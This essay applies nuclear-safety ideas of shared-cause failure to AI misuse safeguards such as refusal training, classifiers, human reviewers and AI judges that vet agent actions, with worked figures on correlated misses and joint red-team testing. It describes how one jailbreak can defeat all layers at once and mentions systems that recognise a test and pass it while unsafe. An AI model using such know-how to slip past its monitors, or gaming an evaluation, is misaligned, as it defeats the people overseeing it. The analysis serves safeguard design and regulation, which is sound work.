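Frequent updates let a developer respond to a new jailbreak within days, and not every update needs a full review. ONR suggests assessing the effect of each change to decide how much of the earlier evidence is still valid. This is sensible, but it requires distinguishing small changes from large ones, which is difficult with AI.

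Competition makes the problem worse. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A developer with a better classifier might similarly decide it can release a more dangerous model. A regulator therefore needs to check whether the whole system is safer, as well as whether the classifier has improved.

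### What reviewers can see

Nuclear reviewers can examine detailed designs, and they divide the work among specialists. For example, the NRC expects a reactor safety engineer to check the accident calculations while an instrumentation specialist judges whether a backup is independent. An AI regulator may have neither the legal right to see how a developer built its safeguards nor enough staff to understand them. ONR concluded that both companies and regulators need people who know both AI and the particular application. For a claim about biological weapons, that means specialists in machine learning, security and biology.

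Laws can provide access and budgets can pay for staff, so this difference need not be permanent. But even with complete access, regulators would learn less from an AI model than from a reactor's design. An engineer reviewing conventional software can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. Adelard explains that this is not possible with a trained model, because its behaviour comes largely from its data. The three nuclear regulators add that reactor operators can memorise their plant's logic circuits and readily notice when one malfunctions. Nobody can inspect the weights of two models in this way to see whether both would miss the same problems.

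AI reviewers therefore have to rely more on experiments and on records of how the developer made each safeguard. Those records can show a shared base model, training set or written policy, as a circuit diagram can show a shared power supply.

The records may belong to somebody else, though. Many companies build products on models they buy from a supplier, and ONR notes that suppliers of AI to nuclear plants may withhold evidence to protect their intellectual property. Under British nuclear law, the plant's operator remains accountable for safety whatever its contractors do, so it has a reason to insist on the evidence before buying.

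### Where AI regulators have the advantage

AI safeguards are much easier to test together than reactor safeguards. Engineers cannot break large pipes in a working plant to see whether the main system and the backup both respond, but an AI developer can send a million harmful requests through two safeguards and record every decision. The table shows how many joint failures to expect if each safeguard misses 1 request in 100.

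| Harmful requests tested | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if 10% of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,081 |

A test with 1,000 requests would probably not be enough to tell these two cases apart, but one with 20,000 usually would. Regulators of reactor software have never had evidence like this, so they have to reason from the design.

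The nuclear regulators' warning about relying on testing alone still applies. They were concerned about rare failures in systems with too many internal states to test, and even a million requests to an AI system may not include the one that matters most. The requests also have to be varied, because a million rewordings of the same 200 requests test little more than 200 cases. Skilled human attackers are scarcer and slower than automated tests, so the largest samples will usually come from automated attacks, which are weaker. Even so, a test that finds a large overlap between the safeguards' failures is enough to reject a claim of independence, and it may take only a few days.

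Suspending an AI service is also usually cheaper than shutting down a power station, whose owner has to find replacement electricity. A developer can switch off one ability, such as detailed help with virology, and leave the rest running. The two models that Anthropic had to withdraw in June 2026 were back in less than three weeks. The cost will rise as hospitals and other essential services come to depend on particular models, and a regulator may then hesitate to suspend them.

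A regulator does not need to settle every question before people start using a service, as long as suspending it remains easy. ONR describes a cautious way to learn from early use of AI in nuclear plants. Operators begin with strict controls when they are unsure how reliable the AI is, record its mistakes, and relax the controls that turn out to be unnecessary. ONR adds that the system must be able to fail safely while they are learning. A hosted chatbot may meet that condition, but a model with published weights cannot, because the developer cannot restore the controls.

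## How could an AI regulator judge a particular claim?

Consider an invented case. A developer wants to release a chatbot that could give serious help to somebody making a biological weapon. The developer tells the regulator that it has three independent safeguards:

- Refusal training misses 5% of harmful requests, so the chatbot answers them.
- A classifier built on the same base model as the chatbot screens every request and misses 4% of the harmful ones. If it flags a request, the service holds back the chatbot's answer.
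- Human reviewers decide whether to release the answers that the service has held back. They wrongly release 10% of the harmful ones.

The developer multiplies 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.10 and gets 0.0002. It claims that only 20 in every 100,000 harmful requests will succeed.

### Two errors in the developer's figure

The developer has treated the reviewers as if they saw every request, but they see only those the classifier flags. Out of 100,000 harmful requests, 5,000 get past refusal training. Even if the classifier's errors are independent, it misses 4% of those, or 200. The reviewers see the other 4,800 and wrongly release 480. In total, 680 harmful requests get through, 34 times the developer's figure.

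If the service blocked everything the classifier flagged, only the 200 would succeed. The reviewers therefore make the system less safe, although they also let through harmless requests that the classifier flags by mistake. This helps customers, but it should not count as a third layer of protection.

The other error concerns the shared base model. Suppose the classifier misses 30% of the requests that refusal training misses, because both misinterpret the same kinds of request. Then the classifier fails to flag 1,500 requests, and the reviewers release 10% of the remaining 3,500.

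| Assumption | Never flagged | Wrongly released | Total per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three failure rates can be multiplied | | | 20 |
| Reviewers see only flagged requests | 200 | 480 | 680 |
| The classifier also misses 30% of what refusal training misses | 1,500 | 350 | 1,850 |

If people made 1,000 of these requests a year, the developer's figure would mean one success every five years, while the figure in the last row would mean more than one a month.

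Testing the classifier alone would not reveal the problem. If it also misses 2,500 of the 95,000 requests that the chatbot refuses, it misses 4,000 altogether, which matches the 4% that the developer reported.

The 30% figure is invented but not unusually pessimistic. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions. They both missed 5.2%, so each missed about half of what the other missed.

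For two safeguards with different miss rates, a and b, the general formula is

P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where r is the correlation between their misses. In the invented case r is about 0.30, which sounds modest but makes joint misses seven and a half times as common as multiplication predicts. Yang's six pairs of AI judges had correlations between 0.33 and 0.60 when a referral to a human counted as a miss.

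### The order of the questions

The regulator could examine the claim by asking six questions:

1. How severe is the harm?
2. What do the safeguards share?
3. How often do they fail together in tests that somebody else chose?
4. What happens if all the safeguards with a shared cause of failure fail at once?
5. Which backup does not share that cause and acts in time?
6. What changes would reopen the approval?

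These steps adapt the NRC's criteria in *Branch Technical Position 7-19*. Their order saves work, because the review can end almost at once if the harm is minor. A list of what the safeguards share takes little effort to compile and helps testers decide where to look. Even after testing, the regulator assumes that the safeguards fail together, because no practical test can rule that out.

### Severity and shared causes

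The hypothetical developer should expect the most demanding review because help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths. Regulators don't need this kind of analysis for minor failures, such as a chatbot occasionally writing a rude poem.

The regulator should judge severity for the whole system. The NRC warns that a system can matter more to safety than any one of its functions, because the functions may depend on each other in hidden ways. An AI developer might similarly use one classifier in a dozen products, so a weakness in it would affect them all.

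The developer then has to disclose what its safeguards have in common. Several of the checks in this table come from Ghanem.

| What they might share | The invented developer's answer | How the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The chatbot and the classifier use the same one | Trace each model's origins, including any model that generated its training data |
| Data | Both learned from examples of one written policy | Measure how far the training sets overlap |
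| Tools | One program prepared the data and scored the tests | Audit the settings and score a sample by another method |
| Staff | One team wrote the policy and trained the reviewers | Have outside specialists label some of the same requests |
| Triggers | Reviews and account bans both wait for the classifier's flag | Find out what each safeguard does if the flag never comes |
| Infrastructure | All the safeguards run on one cloud service | Switch off each part in a test and see what stops working |

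The answer about triggers matters most here. The developer may have thought of account bans as a fourth safeguard, but a request that the classifier misses won't trigger a review or a ban.

Yang's results also suggest that changing suppliers helps little. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.50, within the range for judges from a single company. Pairing a judge with a layer of fixed rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the Claude judges missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But the rules missed 53% on a set of cloud-computing and software-supply tasks they had not been written for.

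### Testing the safeguards together

Somebody other than the developer should choose the test requests, because the developer's staff may overlook the same dangers in writing the tests as they did in building the safeguards. Every safeguard should process every request, even if another has already stopped it. Otherwise the testers can't tell which requests would have defeated both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three results that are easy to confuse:

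- whether an attacker can get help with the same harmful task past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each
- whether two safeguards miss the same prompt
- how often an attacker defeats the complete system

Testing safeguards separately does not reliably show how well they work together. One safeguard can change the text that the next one sees, so even a test of two safeguards on identical prompts may not match what happens when they work in sequence. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a system with seven safeguards and compared the results with an estimate based on attacking each safeguard separately. In every comparison precise enough to reveal a difference, the estimate made the system look safer than it was. A regulator should base its decision mainly on attacks against the complete system, and use the records of individual safeguards to find out why safeguards fail.

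The testers' incentives matter too. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the testers are hired attackers who earn large sums for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. They know at least as much about the system as real attackers would. The developer doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' requests, except through the routine patching that real attackers would also face, so the safeguards can't simply learn to recognise these testers' methods.

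The regulator must also decide what counts as stopping a request. One of Yang's judges often referred dangerous actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as successes, but 9.8% if they did not. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. At the invented developer, a reviewer may still release the answer to a flagged request, so flagging a request should not count as stopping it.

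A fairly small test would expose the developer's error. The developer's figure predicts 0.4 successes in 2,000 harmful requests, but we would expect about 37. With 20,000 requests, about 1,000 would get past refusal training, and the testers could see that the classifier missed roughly 300 of those instead of 40.

### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose instead that a different developer tests its whole system on n harmful requests and none succeeds. The 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which applies to a reactor system's record, applies here too. It comes from setting the probability of a clean result to 5%, where p is the true success rate:

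(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The table shows what different tests can support.

| Requests tested, with no successes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000, the invented developer's claim |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If exactly 1 in 5,000 requests succeeds, an honest developer would usually fail to get a perfect result in the third row. We expect three successes in 15,000 requests, and the chance of seeing none is 5%. The regulator could allow a few successes in a larger test. With one success, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the developer would need nearly 24,000 requests to support the same claim.

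The bound still depends on the tests being independent and representative, so 15,000 rewordings of the same 300 requests may support a bound of only about 1 in 100. Kaur (2026) adds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that good results must reflect a general ability to resist harmful requests. A system that has learned to recognise a particular test may pass it and still be unsafe.

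Kaur also calculates how little a regulator can learn about rare harms from a clean result. If a regulator initially considers harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely, then after 520 prompts without a failure it should still put the probability of the higher rate at about 44%.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than ordinary prompts. Suppose they would defeat a weak system in 90% of their campaigns and a strong one in 10%. By Kaur's calculation, one campaign that the system withstands would be as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure in the previous example. These percentages are illustrative, and regulators rarely know the real ones. If attackers defeat weak and strong systems at the same rate, their results provide no evidence about which kind they are facing.

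Testers can also estimate how likely they are to meet a kind of failure they haven't seen before. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for calculating an upper bound on this probability as testing continues. The developer stops testing only when the bound falls below a limit set in advance, which is a better rule than stopping when time or money runs out. In the basic version of the method, the test inputs must come from the same population throughout.

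Attackers aren't restricted in this way. If somebody invents a new kind of jailbreak next month, requests that use it will be unlike anything in the test, so the 3/n bound will not apply to them. A regulator can't solve this by asking for more test requests of the old kind.

### If everything with a shared cause fails

A coping analysis deals with this problem by assuming that the shared failure has happened. For the invented chatbot, the regulator assumes that somebody has found a trick that stops the base model from recognizing harmful requests. The chatbot answers and the classifier flags nothing, so the reviewers have nothing to review and nobody gets banned. All three safeguards on the developer's list have failed, along with the account ban, which the developer didn't list.

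The next step is to estimate how much harm would follow and how soon. Clymer and colleagues describe the closest thing to a coping analysis for AI misuse. They simulate amateurs who start dangerous projects at different times, then assume that a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable limit. The hypothetical developer has promised to correct such problems within one month, so it appears to have time to spare.

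Two assumptions need checking. The month starts when the developer identifies the problem, so the developer has to notice the jailbreak within two months of its appearance. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not lead more people to attempt a dangerous project. A widely publicised one probably would, and the limit would then arrive sooner. A regulator could ask the developer to rerun the simulation with ten times as many attempts.

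The numbers in such a model come largely from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs highly uncertain. Building the model still requires a developer to state what protection remains after the worst shared failure, which for the invented developer is none.

### A backup that acts in time

The developer now needs a backup that is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the base model. The table compares some possibilities.

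| Possible backup | Could the same weakness defeat it? | Would it act in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans based on the classifier's flags | Yes | No, because there would be no flags |
| A classifier built on another company's model | Possibly, so it needs joint testing | Yes, before the user sees the answer |
| Fixed rules that block particular technical terms | Less likely, but rewording may defeat them | Yes, before the user sees the answer |
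| Reviewers who read a random sample of all conversations | Less likely, if they see no scores from the classifier | Only for harm that develops slowly |
| Removing the dangerous subject from the public service | No, if the model never learned it | Yes, because it works in advance |

Random sampling is useful for noticing a jailbreak that many people are using, but it would probably miss a single careful attacker. If reviewers read 1% of all conversations, about 300 harmful ones must take place before the reviewers have a 95% chance of having read at least one.

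When the backup depends on people, the regulator should add up the time they need to notice the problem, decide what to do and make the change. A two-week response may be soon enough if an attacker needs months in a laboratory, but it's useless if an AI agent can break into a hospital's computers in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open question. For these, the regulator should either require an automatic backup or not allow the public to use the AI ability that could cause the harm.

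The developer also has to show that its people can do the job. Ghanem suggests planting cases known to be dangerous and counting how many the reviewers catch without help, comparing the time they spend with the time a competent reviewer needs, and checking how often they disagree with the software. If the software makes mistakes and the reviewers never overrule it, they are probably not reviewing its decisions. A developer cannot be sure that it can shut off an ability in an hour if it has never tried, and regular drills would show how long it takes.

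### Changes that reopen the approval

The regulator should approve a particular combination of safeguards. The NRC asks its reviewers to consider whether a modification would weaken the redundancy, diversity, separation or independence described in a plant's safety report. An AI regulator could assess modifications in the same way if the developer has to describe these properties in its application.

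For the invented chatbot, the regulator could require a new joint test in these situations:

- The developer retrains or replaces the chatbot, the classifier or their base model.
- It changes the classifier's threshold or the policy behind it.
- It offers the chatbot through a new product with different safeguards.
- It changes what the reviewers see or how many cases each must handle.
- Somebody discovers an attack that defeats two of the safeguards.

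A small update might only require rerunning a confidential set of tests. If the joint miss rate has risen above an agreed limit, the developer should withdraw the update until the regulator has looked at it. If the developer replaces the base model, the review should start again from the list of shared causes.

A new version of a model should be tested even if it performs better on average. In Yang's work, a newer version of one judge missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while an older version missed 21 under somewhat different conditions. Developers may not know which version they are using. For 50 of 112 batches of cases, the service ran a different model version from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, the switch was visible only in the log that recorded the version for each call. A regulator should require such logs, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the system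 in use is the one that passed the test.

The approval should also expire unless someone renews it. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, paid attackers keep looking for weaknesses after release, and they may buy jailbreaks on the black market, as real users might.

### Full, partial or no credit

The regulator can decide separately how much credit to give each safeguard after the first, instead of having to accept or reject the whole claim.

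| Credit | How the regulator counts the safeguard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full | At its ordinary miss rate, so multiplication is valid | No important shared cause; large joint tests in which it does as well on requests that others miss as on other harmful requests; the same result against skilled attackers; proof that it acts in time |
| Partial | At the highest plausible miss rate on requests that the others miss | Disclosure of shared causes; joint tests chosen by outsiders; proof that it acts in time |
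| None | As if it did not exist | The developer has no joint tests, or the safeguard acts too late or relies on one that has already failed |

A regulator should start by giving a claim of independence no credit, because the developer makes the claim and has the evidence. Partial credit works like the deliberately high failure probabilities that Dorman allowed for reactor software.

Suppose outside testers find that the invented classifier misses 300 of 1,000 requests that got past refusal training. Allowing for chance, its true miss rate on such requests could be about 32.5%. The regulator uses that figure, so it counts 1,625 of every 100,000 harmful requests as unflagged. It gives the reviewers no credit and adds the 338 answers they would wrongly release, for a total of about 1,960. The developer could remove the 338 by blocking every flagged request about dangerous biology, but it would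 also refuse more legitimate scientists.

These figures come from ordinary test requests. A regulator should give the classifier no credit against a new attack on the base model, so the developer still needs a backup. I expect the regulator would refuse this application and invite a new one that includes a backup from the table.

Developers will rarely get full credit. In Yang's study, the number of actions missed by both the fixed rules and the AI judges was almost exactly what multiplying their miss rates predicts, but there were too few joint misses to be confident that the true correlation was small. Yang concluded that "independence was not established". A developer with results like these would get partial credit, which might be nearly as good as full credit because the highest plausible miss rate falls as the tests get larger.

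### The burden on small developers

Only the largest companies might be able to afford the full assessment. An AI regulator could partly avoid this problem by matching the assessment to the importance of the system, as the NRC does. Most small developers make products that could not cause a catastrophe, so they would only need to answer the question about severity. If a small developer builds on a larger company's model, the larger company could provide much of the evidence once for all its customers, but each customer would still have to test the safeguards it added or removed.

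A developer can also avoid the most expensive tests by claiming less. If it doesn't ask for credit for a second safeguard, it doesn't have to prove that the two safeguards are independent. It might instead remove a dangerous ability that its customers don't need.

The objection has some force for a small company with a very capable model. Skilled attackers are expensive to hire, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could burden companies unnecessarily and "cry wolf". They describe cheaper variations of their method. The regulator could also keep a shared set of confidential tests and pay for some of the attackers. But a weapon made with a small company's chatbot would kill just as many people, so the regulator should not lower the standard for small companies.

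### Does forced diversity add weak safeguards?

Developers might respond to these rules by adding poor safeguards just because they are different. Each could refuse harmless requests, introduce new faults and take money from improving the best safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results support this concern. Most of the seven safeguards they tested did little or nothing to stop the attacks, yet the complete system refused most of the harmless requests, including some that none of the safeguards refused when tested alone.

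This is a good argument against requiring a fixed number of different safeguards, but a weaker one against measuring what each safeguard adds. Yang counted the dangerous actions that a group of three AI judges all missed but an added safeguard caught. Across four such groups, a layer of 174 rules caught 86, a fourth AI judge caught 22, and a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns caught 9. The list added a little even though it missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the combined system, because the judges already caught everything new that those rules found.

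A less accurate safeguard can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the invented developer replaced its classifier with one that misses 10% of harmful requests overall but only 12% of those that get past refusal training. The number of unflagged requests would fall from 1,500 to 600 per 100,000, even though the new classifier would do worse when tested alone.

Before giving credit to any additional safeguard, the regulator should ask how many harmful requests it stops that the others miss, and how many harmless requests it makes the system refuse. If it stops almost no harmful requests that the others miss, the developer should be free to remove it.
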